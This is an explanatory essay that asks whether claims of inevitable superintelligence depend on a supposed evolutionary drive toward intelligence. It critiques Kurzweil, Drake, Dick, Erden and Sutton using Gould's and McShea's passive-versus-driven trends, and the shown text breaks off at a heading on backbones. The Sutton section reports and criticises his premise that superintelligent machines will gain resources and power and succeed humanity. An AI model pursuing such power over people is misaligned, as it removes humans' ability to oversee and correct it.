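# Does the Case for Inevitable Superintelligence Rest on a Questionable Evolutionary Trend?

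## The argument and the terms it uses

Some writers on artificial intelligence hold that machines far cleverer than people are the next stage of a process that began with the first living cells. Intelligence has been climbing for billions of years, they say, evolution itself supplies the push, and computers are where the climb goes on. They conclude that superintelligence will arrive more or less whatever people decide. In steps, the argument runs:

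1. Intelligence has risen over the history of life.
2. Something inherent in evolution makes it rise.
3. The same tendency continues in technology.
4. So superintelligence is inevitable.

Few defenders state the argument this explicitly. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) comes close in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, where he describes technology as a continuation of biological evolution, and the historian of science Steven Dick (2003) reasons similarly about civilisations on other planets in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*. AI researchers sometimes express this view too. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), a paper written against this outlook, quotes the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's remark that in the long run "humans are not going to remain the crown of creation". The paper criticises many such thinkers for conflating evolution with progress and goodness. That criticism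 applies to people who add a further step, that the outcome is welcome. The four steps concern whether superintelligence is coming and leave open whether it would be good.

### Pattern, mechanism and forecast

The argument combines three kinds of claim. The first is that intelligence has risen, a past pattern that people can check against fossils and living animals. The second is that something inherent in evolution makes it rise, a mechanism that would explain the pattern. The third is a forecast that superintelligence will come. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

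Someone who moves to Chicago in January and records the outdoor temperature will see it rise from about −5 °C to about 25 °C by July. The trend is real, and it happens because the Earth's axis is tilted, so the northern half of the planet leans towards the sun for part of the year and away from it for the rest. If the newcomer instead thought that air had a built-in tendency to get warmer, they would expect about 55 °C the next January, when winter will in fact have returned.

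More readings between January and July would not have exposed the mistake, because both explanations fit them equally well. The newcomer needed readings from a time or place where the two explanations predict different results, such as November or Buenos Aires.

A bad theory can still produce a correct forecast. If the newcomer had predicted in March that April would be warmer, the prediction would have come true. Showing that evolution has no built-in tendency towards intelligence therefore removes one reason to expect superintelligence, but it does not show that superintelligence won't happen.

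Conversely, a real tendency need not reach its end. Acorns tend to grow into oaks, but most never do. Even a strong tendency in living things would need further argument to extend it to machines, since engineers, unlike nature, choose their designs on purpose. The case relies on its third premise for this step, and that premise is easy to overlook.

### The terms from biology

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits that help their bearers reproduce become more common over generations. It requires individuals to differ in inherited traits that affect how many offspring they leave. *Understanding Natural Selection* (2009), an introduction to the subject and to common mistakes about it, credits this process with the evolution of adaptive features, which are traits that suit an organism to its way of life.

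Intelligence is not part of that recipe. Selection favours cleverer animals where cleverness leads to more offspring, and duller ones where a large brain uses more food than it helps the animal get. A biologist can therefore accept that selection made the ancestors of humans cleverer and still reject the inherent-drive claim, that evolution, or the universe, has a built-in tendency to produce ever greater intelligence. The argument needs the inherent-drive claim because a local advantage for one group of apes would not be enough to support its conclusion.

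A lineage is a single line of descent. A clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants. Mammals form a clade, and the chain of populations from the earliest mammals to today's grey squirrels is one lineage within it. The distinction matters for the first premise because "intelligence has risen" might mean that it rose along the lineage leading to humans or that it rose across animals generally.

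A trend is a change that keeps going in one direction over a long period. Understanding Evolution's teaching page *Trends in evolution* explains that one warm day is not a warming trend, and that biologists likewise want some sign that a change is not a random fluctuation. It defines a trend as directional change within a single lineage, or the same sort of change in several. *Evolutionary Trends*, an overview for non-specialists, defines trends more broadly, focusing on the average across many lineages.

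The broader definition counts a rise in a clade's average intelligence as a trend even if it happens only because the less intelligent species died out and the surviving ones did not change. Biologists therefore use a separate term, "dynamic", for how the individual lineages behave during a trend. They call a trend driven when most lineages are under pressure in the same direction, and passive when lineages merely spread out from a lower limit.

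The claim that intelligence has risen also assumes a scale on which a bee, a crow and a person each have a place, and the argument then puts computers on the same scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* shows how awkward a single linear scale is. Bats interpret sonar better than people do, and chess programs beat people at chess, yet such a scale puts a chess program below humans because humans can do a far wider range of things. That ranking gives much of the weight to breadth. Someone who cared more about depth in one task would rank them differently, and it isn't obvious that evolution would show a rise on every such scale.

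### The terms from AI

Superintelligence means a system that far exceeds the best human performance in almost every cognitive task. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* gives much the same definition. The engineering association IEEE explains that the breadth requirement excludes systems that beat people at only a limited set of tasks. A chess program is therefore not a superintelligence, however well it plays.

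People also use less demanding definitions of advanced AI, and often switch between them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, collects eight definitions of advanced AI. The study itself uses "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The listed definition closest to superintelligence requires a system to match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. That is still a little weaker than superintelligence, since a system could meet it by matching those professionals without exceeding them.

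Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The definition is based on effects and doesn't require a particular level of ability. Forecasters often use a tenfold acceleration of economic growth as the measure.

Superintelligence and transformative AI can each exist without the other. Many systems of ordinary human competence, working cheaply and around the clock, might transform an economy without any of them being superintelligent. A superintelligent system would not have that effect while it remained in the laboratory. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when society measurably changes. Their historical example is electricity in American factories, where sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. They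 warn against assuming the same delay for AI, because software spreads much faster than wiring. Still, they note that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

### Inevitable and probable

An outcome is inevitable if it will happen under nearly any choices people make, as spring will. This is a stronger claim than calling it probable, because even a very likely outcome can depend on people's choices. A bridge may be 95 percent likely to open by spring, but the city council can still cancel it.

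The political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, build their account of the AI debate around this distinction. They call people who expect continued AI development to change society profoundly "transformationalists" and people who doubt it "skeptics." They distinguish a strong transformationalist position, which holds that the transformation is certain, from a weak one, which holds that it is likely.

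Their founding example of the strong position is Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer. In 1983 Vinge asserted that a technological "singularity" was coming, after which change would be too fast for humans to follow. He said he was more certain that it would happen than how it would be achieved technically. Ten years later he named three mechanisms that would bring it about: technology keeps accelerating, machines eventually design better machines in an "intelligence explosion", and people compete for an advantage.

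Their example of the weak position is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2009 that such a future depends on present trends in technology continuing and on superintelligence being technically possible. Bostrom thought both conditions were likely but not guaranteed.

Evolution is only one basis for the strong position. Kurzweil argues for it from a trend that he extends back to the beginning of the universe. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, is about as certain in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, but he does not appeal to the history of the universe. On Fisher and Severini's reading, Suleyman relies on a logic internal to technology, where Kurzweil relies on a purpose in the universe. If they are right, refuting the evolutionary premise would not refute Suleyman's version.

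According to Fisher and Severini, anyone who believes AGI is on the horizon must argue that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, that history keeps working in roughly the same way over the long term, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. The strong position also requires complete certainty about each of these claims. Fisher and Severini consider such certainty closer to faith in technology than to science.

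The verdict on the strong position seems fair, but their list is too demanding for the weak one. Someone who gives superintelligence even odds this century doesn't need progress to be exponential forever. Progress only has to be fast enough to get there in time, and they can hold the view without being sure that it will be.

Fisher and Severini also worry that the weak position may tacitly depend on the strong one. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom set aside the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied on surveys of experts, but the experts may have absorbed those same arguments. About 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters ran themselves, and in the more recent survey only 31 percent of those approached replied. These are good reasons to distrust the surveys as an independent check, but they don't establish whether the estimates were too high,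 since people can form a true belief from a poor argument.

### Three views and where they part

People who believe that intelligence has a built-in tendency to rise accept all four steps. They see the brain and the computer as successive products of one process, and the past record as good evidence about the future.

Many biologists think instead that the rise in complexity doesn't require such a tendency. Life began simple, so it had little room to become simpler and a lot of room to become more complex. A few lineages were bound to end up much more complex than the earliest life, even if nothing pushed most lineages that way. This view of the history of life is compatible with almost any opinion about AI.

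A third group expects advanced AI without relying on any evolutionary trend. Its members reason that unguided evolution produced human minds, so engineers can probably build something comparable, and they use current progress in AI to estimate roughly when. They generally describe advanced AI as likely, so they belong with the weak transformationalists.

The three views differ on five questions. One is whether brains have grown larger across the animal record or only in certain branches, since a general drive should show up in most lineages. Another is whether high intelligence evolved many times in separate lineages, which would suggest that evolution reaches it fairly easily. A harder question is how far we can trust the record of life on Earth, since only a planet where intelligence evolved would have anyone on it to ask. This problem applies to those who argue from feasibility as much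 as to those who believe in a drive.

The remaining two disagreements concern the present. One is about how far the measured trends in AI can support a forecast without relying on evolutionary history. The other is about whether competition between companies and between states leaves no one able to choose whether superintelligence gets built. If it does, superintelligence could be inevitable for reasons that have nothing to do with the evolution of brains.

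## The view that intelligence has a built-in tendency to rise

Writers who think intelligence is bound to rise disagree about why. Some credit natural selection, which they think favours clever animals almost everywhere. Others think inventions accumulate, each making the next easier. A few regard the rise as something close to a law of nature. Evidence that refutes one of these explanations may not refute the others.

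### The Law of Accelerating Returns

Kurzweil has worked out the most detailed version. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil reasons roughly as follows:

1. Evolution uses the methods it produced at one stage to create the next stage.
2. Each stage therefore arrives faster than the one before, and progress grows exponentially.
3. Technology is an evolutionary process too, and it carries on where biology leaves off.
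4. Any single technology eventually reaches its limits and stops improving.
5. A new technology then takes over, so overall progress continues.

Exponential growth means multiplying by the same factor in every equal period, as bacteria do when their number doubles each hour. Kurzweil expects such growth because evolution keeps the tools it develops and builds on them. DNA gave living things a precise way to record what had worked. Much later, in the Cambrian explosion roughly 540 million years ago, animals acquired their basic body plans, and evolution could then change a single organ, such as the brain, without redesigning the whole animal. Engineers also build on earlier tools. In a statement of the law for Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), Kurzweil points out that people designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, while later engineers used computers to work out the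 details of the next generation.

A single technology improves along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all. Vacuum tubes followed this curve, and when engineers could barely improve them further, transistors replaced them. Fisher and Severini describe the result as a "cascade of S-curves", each steeper than the last, which together look like one unbroken exponential.

Kurzweil considers the objection that exponential growth ends when resources run out, and gives the example of rabbits in Australia, which multiplied until food and space ran short. He replies that an evolutionary process draws instead on its own growing stock of methods and the variety of its surroundings. He accepts that matter and energy can hold only so much computation, but he doesn't expect that limit to constrain growth for a couple of centuries.

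The physicist Theodore Modis disagrees in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*. He argues that every natural process that looks exponential turns out to be an S-curve, and he estimates that the growth still to come is only about ten times the growth so far. Since both men accept a ceiling, their disagreement is about how high it is, and the growth of rabbit populations or transistor counts can't settle that. Even if Modis is right that there is no runaway growth, the curve could level off far above human ability, and superintelligence would still arrive.

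Kurzweil also gives a small mathematical model, for computing only. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that people gain knowledge at a rate proportional to power:

V = aW and dW/dt = bV, so dW/dt = abW.

A quantity that grows in proportion to its size grows exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate keeps rising, which Kurzweil calls double exponential growth.

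Kurzweil's algebra is correct, but his conclusion is built into his assumptions. If people find the easy ideas first, the rate of discovery might grow only with the square root of knowledge. Knowledge would then grow with the square of time, so it would keep rising but take longer and longer to double. Returns accelerate in some fields and diminish in others, and finding out which requires examining each field. Kurzweil also offers no matching equation for brains, where "knowledge of how to build the next one" has no clear meaning.

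His headline prediction, that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, has a similar weakness. Nobody has defined a year of progress well enough for two people to count the same number. The figure is roughly consistent with his premise, since a rate that doubles every decade would give a total of about 15,000 years.

In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess argues that Kurzweil's schedule becomes absurd if taken literally. Kurzweil fits twenty years' worth of progress into fourteen years, then the same amount into seven. If the periods kept halving, they would add up to 28 years, and infinite progress would arrive in 2028. This argument is a little unfair to Kurzweil, who states that growth rates will stay finite, but it shows how much the forecast depends on which part of the pattern one extends.

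### From a mechanism to a destiny

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) extends this claim about how inventions accumulate into a history of the universe in six epochs. Atoms and molecules held information first, then DNA, then brains, then technology. In the fifth epoch, people merge with their machines, an event he calls the Singularity. In the sixth, intelligence spreads from Earth and fills the matter around it.

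He supports the link between brains and computers by comparing how fast each has grown. He writes that the most advanced mammals added about one cubic inch of brain every hundred thousand years, while people were doubling the capacity of computers roughly every year. He concedes that neither brain size nor computing capacity alone determines intelligence.

Kurzweil says the universe's "ultimate destiny" is to be filled with intelligence, and that one of his earlier books presents a future "headed inevitably toward machines greatly exceeding human intelligence". *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his forecasts, describes the law as an attempt to prove that the Singularity is inevitable, not merely likely.

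In his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil writes that a transition he described in 2005 as being in its "early stages" is now entering its "culmination". According to Publishers Weekly, he still expects the Singularity around 2045, when interfaces will connect people's brains to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud. A Cato Institute review states his law of accelerating returns much more narrowly, as the claim that information technologies get exponentially better and cheaper. That claim doesn't depend on any view about DNA or the Big Bang.

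The argument is weakest where it moves from accumulation to inevitability. Kurzweil says that when other species learn to make or use a tool, their skill soon levels off, and that only human technology has kept accelerating. By his account, then, accumulation stalls in nearly every lineage that begins it. A built-in tendency would have to ensure that some lineage gets past the stall, and the evidence he gives for this is that humans did.

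### The chart of milestones

Kurzweil's main evidence for a single process is a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". The horizontal axis shows how long ago an event happened, and the vertical axis shows how long it took for the next event to follow. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The events run from the origin of life in one corner to the personal computer in the opposite corner, with complex cells, the Cambrian explosion, reptiles, mammals, primates, upright walking, spoken language, agriculture, writing, printing, the industrial revolution and the telephone in between. The points fall close to a straight line.

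Two of his intervals illustrate the line's slope. Life began roughly four billion years before he wrote, and he puts the first cells two billion years after that. The personal computer appeared roughly 28 years before he wrote, and he puts the World Wide Web fourteen years after that. Each interval is about half the time from its first event to his writing. If every interval is the same fraction of that time, the line has a slope of one.

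The line implies infinitely many milestones before the present, whenever the present is, just as you could take infinitely many steps toward a wall without passing it if each step covered half the remaining distance. Someone drawing the chart in 1900, with the telephone and electric light as the latest entries, could have found much the same line and announced that the Singularity was due that year. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly makes the related point that a technological singularity will always seem about to happen.

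Critics argue that the line appears because people chose the milestones by looking back from themselves. After the first mammals, every biological event on Kurzweil's chart belongs to the lineage that led to humans, and bats and birds don't appear. People also remember more about recent times. Suppose a historian lists about the same number of events from 10 to 100 years ago, from 100 to 1,000 years ago, and from 1,000 to 10,000 years ago. Plotted on these axes, the list would give a line with a slope of about one even if the world had changed at a constant pace.

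Kurzweil anticipated the complaint. He replied that the line doesn't depend on his own choice of events, and he plotted fifteen lists of key events together, including lists from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The lists differ in dates and details, which thickens the line, but the acceleration remains. He then cited Modis, who had merged such lists into 28 "canonical milestones" that followed the same trend.

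In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2005) accuses Kurzweil of neglecting precise definitions, careful checking of data and estimates of uncertainty. He adds that all the data behind these charts came from two of his own articles, and that he had tried to make the sources independent with little success. Two of the fifteen lists carry Modis's name. In an appendix on the milestones, he also explains that each date is generally an average over a cluster of events, so the gaps between dates depend partly on how he grouped the events.

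Even fifteen fully independent lists would not have answered the objection, because Kurzweil's fifteen compilers were all human beings living at about the same time, and most of them were telling the story of how the modern human world came about. Similarly, fifteen people asked on the same street corner to name the city's landmarks would all name many nearby and few across town. Their agreement would show that nobody's list was eccentric, but not that landmarks cluster around that corner. A better check would be a list compiled from another vantage point. A history of the oak or the honeybee, for example, would contain very little from the past five centuries apart from what people had done to the species.

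The critics therefore have the stronger argument, at least on whether a single law describes both the evolution of cells and the development of computers. They haven't shown that nothing accelerated. Toolmakers in the early Stone Age produced similar tools for hundreds of thousands of years, and nobody thinks technology changes that slowly today. But the case for recent acceleration has to rest on measurements of technology, and adding the Cambrian explosion to the same chart doesn't strengthen it.

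The idea of such a law is not new. Fisher and Severini recount that the historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904, which he extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction and later extended to human thought. Adams predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Because he extrapolated from coal, his prediction is weak evidence that he foresaw modern AI.

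### Selection for cleverness

Frank Drake, the astronomer who in 1960 carried out the first radio search for extraterrestrial intelligence, gave a more biological argument. In *Paleontological Tests*, the astrophysicist Charles Lineweaver (2007) recalls asking him on a flight why he expected other planets to have produced beings able to build radio telescopes. Drake answered that the fossil record shows brains becoming steadily more capable, and that even mass extinctions did not set them back.

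Drake thought that extinctions might speed up the rise of intelligence. When the environment suddenly changes, animals with better brains are more likely to survive, so each catastrophe leaves a cleverer set of survivors. He said this happens in "all varieties of animals" and is not a fluke in one small group. He concluded that, given enough time, life on a planet can produce many intelligent species. Carl Sagan took a similar position in a debate with the biologist Ernst Mayr.

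This version of the inherent-drive claim deserves some credit because biologists can test it. The claim about extinctions is plausible but far from obvious. When food disappears, a small animal that needs little of it may outlive a clever one with a large brain to feed, and seeds can survive underground for years with no brain at all. Major extinctions are also tens of millions of years apart, so a trait that helps only during them would have to persist through long stretches when ordinary selection might favour something else. Lineweaver quotes Drake to disagree with him, mainly about what the fossil brains show.

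Steven Dick's argument concerns competition between societies rather than animals. His Intelligence Principle holds that cultures change mainly because people try to preserve what they know, add to it and become cleverer. He concludes that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". His two main reasons are that individuals, groups and societies all seek knowledge because it gives them an advantage over others, and that larger brains and greater intelligence allowed *Homo sapiens* to outcompete other human species. He warns that a society able to raise its intelligence would choose not to "at its own peril".

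From this he concludes that almost all civilisations on other planets are artificial. The oldest could be billions of years old, and he thinks a technological civilisation needs at most about a thousand years to replace biological intelligence with artificial intelligence. If civilisations last a billion years, then about one in a million is still biological at any given time. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody knows how long civilisations last. Dick acknowledges that our own case establishes only that a civilisation with radio can last a hundred years.

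He also acknowledges that no widely accepted theory of cultural evolution exists, and that without one he can only extrapolate current trends using very general evolutionary ideas. He adopts the Intelligence Principle at that point in the argument, without deriving it from anything firmer.

Dick needs to show that societies will raise their members' basic intelligence whenever they can, but his own evidence doesn't support this. He says that the capacity of the human brain hasn't changed in 100,000 years. Over that time people developed agriculture, writing and science, so knowledge grew enormously while biological intelligence stayed the same. The history of culture is good evidence that societies pursue knowledge, but it contains no earlier case of a society raising its members' basic intelligence.

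Dick also considers the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's proposal to preserve human nature by regulating biotechnology. Dick thinks such restraints may weaken over the long run as the principle takes effect. This repeats the inevitability claim, which depends on competition between societies and does not require evolution to favour cleverness in animals.

### Reusing what already works

In *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025), Zeki Doruk Erden treats a technological singularity as the continuation of an acceleration that began with life. His account resembles Kurzweil's, but he is more careful about the biology.

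Very different animals share a set of old genes and cell processes that have changed little over very long periods. Evolution produces new bodies largely by changing when, where and how strongly these processes work. Erden's most striking example is the fruit fly's *Eyeless* gene, which normally helps build eyes on the head. When it became active in the wing, an eye-like structure with light-sensitive cells grew there. The structure couldn't see because it had no proper connection to the nervous system, but one small change had set off an entire building programme that already existed.

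Growing bodies also adjust to changes in their own parts. If a mutation makes a leg bone longer, the leg doesn't need separate mutations to lengthen everything else. Muscle cells position themselves by signals from the bone and skin, nerves send out extra branches and keep those that find a target, and blood vessels grow towards cells short of oxygen. Large changes can therefore happen quickly and fairly safely. Erden thinks technology advances the same way, by recombining inventions that already work.

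His dates for the major steps differ from Kurzweil's. He puts the first life 3.5 to 4 billion years ago, complex cells 2 to 2.5 billion, multicellular life about 1 billion, vertebrates about 500 million and the human genus about 3 million. The gaps shrink from around 1.5 billion years to around half a billion, a threefold speed-up. Over the same period, the gaps on Kurzweil's chart shrink from two billion years to about one million. Much of the difference comes from how many stages of primate evolution each author included.

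Erden accepts that his intervals are broadly comparable. He says the acceleration is in the organisms' complexity and abilities, which he claims rose exponentially from one step to the next. But he explains in a note that he uses "exponential" as a concept for processes that keep speeding up through their own improvements, and he doesn't measure complexity, so readers have no curve to check.

Reuse also explains how evolution can move fast but not which way it will go. The developmental machinery that lets some fish grow sharp eyes also let cave fish lose theirs. The same flexibility could make an animal cleverer, or give it better armour and a smaller brain. To argue that intelligence tends to rise, Erden also needs a reason why selection would usually favour it, something like Drake's claim.

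He also doesn't think AI inherits the acceleration automatically. He argued that the neural networks of 2025 could not drive a singularity, because training them on something new destroyed what they had already learned, and he proposed designs closer to biological development. Engineering changes quickly, so that limitation may not last, but the condition behind it matters more for the evolutionary argument. If acceleration comes from preserving and reusing what works, it will continue in machines only if they can do this too, and the history of biological evolution doesn't guarantee that they will.

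### Sutton's case for succession

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped to found reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn from rewards, reaches the strongest conclusion of all. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". He gave four premises:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant point of view about how to run the world.
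2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

None of the four premises mentions the evolution of animals. Sutton places AI in a cosmic story that runs from dust to stars, planets, life and then designed things. He says that humans, animals and plants copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas people can understand and alter what they design. But he tells this story after the argument, to explain why people should feel proud of the transition. Someone could reject the story and still accept the premises.

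The premises are all plausible but not certain. If each had a 90 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, there would be about a 66 percent chance that all of them were true. That probability would be alarming, but it wouldn't make the conclusion inevitable. The premise about resources and power looks the weakest. Cleverer people don't reliably rule over less clever ones, and a superintelligence might lack legal rights, physical control or any wish for power. Sutton would presumably reply that a large enough gap in intelligence overcomes such obstacles, as it did between humans and chimpanzees. That may be true, but he would need to support it with an argument about machines and their goals. The absence of a world authority matters because it means that nobody can call a halt, as Vinge also argued, citing competition.

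### What each version predicts about other lineages

An explanation of how humans became intelligent should have consequences for creatures that are not our ancestors. The authors differ widely here.

| Author | What pushes intelligence upwards | What to expect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Drake | Selection for problem-solving, especially in catastrophes | Growing brains in most kinds of animal |
| Dick | Competition between societies for knowledge | No trend in animals without culture, but machine intelligence in almost every old civilisation |
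| Kurzweil | Accumulation of earlier inventions, within a cosmic destiny | A plateau wherever creatures can't build on their inventions |
| Erden | Reuse of old biological processes | Long stable periods and sudden bursts of complexity in many lineages |
| Sutton | Research that nobody is able to stop | No prediction about animals |

Drake's claim is the most vulnerable to fossil evidence. It would be wrong if brains stayed the same size in most lineages, whatever happened to apes. Erden's bursts of complexity could occur throughout the animal kingdom without most of them involving intelligence, so finding them would support his mechanism more than his forecast. The fossil record has little bearing on Dick's and Sutton's forecasts, which would still stand even if human intelligence had been a complete accident.

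The cosmic version of Kurzweil's view is the hardest to test on Earth because it requires only that intelligence emerge somewhere and then spread. A million lineages with unchanging brains would not count against it as long as one succeeded. Other planets would provide a test. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026) follow this line of thought in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, writing that if evolution tends to increase complexity, then the appearance of intelligent beings is "a certainty and just a matter of time". They assume the typical wait is about four billion years, although they admit that each planet may have its own timescale.

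Even if that premise is true, it doesn't show that intelligence tends to rise, because living things can become more complex without becoming more intelligent. Rahvar and Rouhani acknowledge that they are assuming the rise in complexity will eventually produce an industrial species. They then ask why we have detected no other civilisations. Suppose the galaxy has a million Earth-like planets, each stays habitable for five billion years, and each produces one technological civilisation. If each civilisation lasted 5,000 years, the galaxy would contain one at any given moment, on average. If they lasted much longer, we would expect others to exist now. So if intelligence is bound to arise wherever life does, the lack of detections suggests that civilisations are short-lived or that we have failed to notice them. If it isn't, neither explanation is needed, because there may never have been many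 civilisations.

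## The view that a rising maximum needs no drive

Drake, Kurzweil and Erden all start from the fact that the most complex creatures alive today are far more complex than anything that lived three billion years ago. They then look for something that drove the increase. Many biologists doubt that anything did, because life began so simple that it could hardly become anything but more complex.

### Starting next to a wall

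The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known version of this argument in *Full House* (1996). The first living things formed from chemicals in the early oceans, so they must have been about as simple as a living thing can be. Evolution could not start by "precipitating a lion out of the primeval soup". Gould calls this lower limit the left wall, because it is at the left edge of a graph on which complexity increases to the right.

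A species that began near the minimum complexity for life could become more complex, but it had almost no room to become simpler. As species multiplied, a few drifted far above that minimum, so the maximum complexity rose. Complexity didn't have to be useful in general for this to happen. The same reasoning applies to intelligence, since the first cells had no nervous system and so began at the lowest point of that scale too.

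Gould also points to bacteria, which are the oldest fossils, from about 3.5 billion years ago, and are still the most numerous living things. A force that pushed all life towards complexity should have raised the most common level of complexity, but that level has not changed.

The most complex creatures of successive periods also do not form a line of descent. Gould's list includes a jellyfish, a trilobite, an armoured fish, a dinosaur, a sabre-toothed cat and a human, and none of these descends from the one before it. Similarly, the height of the world's tallest building has risen as the title passed from city to city, without any building growing.

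These facts count against a force that acts on all life, but there could still be one that acts, for example, on animals and not on bacteria. Gould accepted that such a force was possible, and he thought biologists could look for it in groups that began well away from the wall, where descendants could become either simpler or more complex.

### A thousand random walks

A small calculation shows the effect of a lower limit on complexity alone. Suppose 1,000 lineages start at a complexity of 0, and each moves one unit up or down at every step with equal odds. No lineage can go below 0, so one at 0 always moves up to 1. For comparison, another 1,000 lineages follow the same rules but have a 60 percent chance of moving up.

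| | Equal odds, 100 steps | Equal odds, 400 steps | 60 percent up, 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest lineage | 0 | 0 | about 22 |
| Mean | about 8 | about 16 | about 82 |
| Highest lineage | about 34 | about 68 | about 144 |

When steps up and down are equally likely, they largely cancel, so the typical distance from the start grows only with the square root of the number of steps. The standard deviation is 10 after 100 steps and 20 after 400. The wall turns every negative position into a positive one, and the average distance from 0 is about 0.8 standard deviations, or 8 and 16. The farthest of 1,000 lineages is usually about 3.4 standard deviations from 0, at 34 after 100 steps and 68 after 400. After 400 steps, about 200 lineages are still at 4 or below, and the most common value is 2, as it was after 100.

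If each step has a 60 percent chance of going up, a lineage gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 units per step on average, or 80 units in 400 steps. The standard deviation is again just under 20, and the lowest of 1,000 lineages usually ends a little over three standard deviations below the mean, at about 17. These figures ignore the wall, which helps lineages that start badly. Including it raises the mean to about 82 and the lowest lineage to about 22.

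The highest lineage rises with or without an upward bias, so Kurzweil's chart of milestones, which follows only the record holder, would show a rise in either case. The two cases differ at the bottom of the range, where only the unbiased lineages remain.

Gould goes further and says that the maximum can keep rising even if most lineages tend to get simpler. Natural selection often simplifies parasites. The adult *Sacculina*, a barnacle that lives on crabs, is little more than a bag of reproductive tissue with roots that draw food from its host. He admits that this example can also be used against him, because *Sacculina* larvae go through a very elaborate series of stages. The arithmetic also supports only a weak version of his claim. If every lineage has a 60 percent chance of moving down at each step, the highest of 1,000 soon stops climbing and hovers around 18. After that, the all-time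 record creeps up only through rare runs of luck or growth in the number of lineages.

### Passive and driven trends

The terms "driven" and "passive" come from the biologist Daniel McShea, who defined them in 1994. The biased walk is driven because every lineage has the same upward push wherever it stands. *Evolutionary Trends* explains that McShea calls a trend passive when the forces differ from lineage to lineage. The equal-odds walk is passive because the wall affects only the lineages that touch it.

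The terms "passive" and "driven" don't identify the cause of a trend. In a passive trend, each species may be responding to strong pressures of its own, and natural selection may maintain the lower limit on complexity by eliminating anything simpler. A driven trend can come from selection or from the way bodies develop, if some changes arise more easily than their opposites.

The distinction between driven and passive trends matters most for prediction. McShea considered the popular idea that primates have become steadily cleverer and that humans will therefore become cleverer still. That inference is reasonable if the trend is driven. But humans are about as far from the wall as any species has been, so if the trend is passive, they are as likely to lose intelligence as to gain it.

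### Three tests and how they fail

McShea proposed three ways to tell passive trends from driven ones. The easiest is to track a group's minimum. If the minimum stays put while the maximum rises, the trend is probably passive. If the whole range shifts upwards, the trend is probably driven.

This test can mislead in either direction. Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011), in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, point out that small or simple creatures might survive a strong general push if they don't compete with the large or complex ones. The minimum can also rise with no push at all if a mass extinction happens to kill the simplest species. Even the recorded minimum may reflect how fossils are collected, as in one group of shelled plankton that Gould discusses, where the smallest recorded size depends on the mesh of the sieves that palaeontologists use.

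A more direct test compares species with their ancestors and counts how many became more complex and how many became simpler. It examines the individual steps, which is where the two random walks differ. But palaeontologists can rarely identify a true ancestor, so they often have to use an older species from the same genus. They also have to avoid ancestors close to the wall, since most of their descendants will be more complex under either kind of trend.

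The remaining test uses a smaller branch, or subclade, that began well away from the wall. If the trend is passive, the subclade's species should spread about equally in both directions. If it is driven, McShea expected their distribution to be skewed, with a longer tail in the direction the lineages are moving.

The biased walk shows how the skewness test can miss a real drive. All 1,000 lineages take the same number of steps, so their final values form a nearly symmetrical distribution around 82. A drive produces skew if some lineages take many more steps than others, which may be common in nature but isn't guaranteed. A branch can also be skewed for another reason, such as a local limit on how small its members can get.

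#### A driven trend in body size

Cope's rule, named after the nineteenth-century fossil hunter Edward Drinker Cope, is the claim that animals tend to get larger as they evolve. In 1998 John Alroy tested it on more than 1,500 species of North American fossil mammals by matching younger species with older relatives. The younger species were consistently larger, so this trend was driven. Small mammals survived throughout, so anyone who looked only at the minimum size could have missed the trend.

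Cope's rule fits other groups much less well. Gould reports David Jablonski's study of 58 genera of fossil clams from the coastal plains of the United States. The largest late species was bigger than the largest early one in 33 genera, but the smallest species had also grown in only 11 of these. The other 22 may look like support for Cope, but their smallest species had stayed the same size or shrunk, so the size range had widened without moving upwards.

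Horses, once the textbook example of evolution toward larger size, changed little in size for their first 35 million years. After that, some lineages grew larger, some stayed the same and some shrank. The only survivors happen to be large. If the dwarf horse *Nannippus* had survived instead, few people would have thought that horses tend to evolve to be larger.

#### A passive trend in backbones

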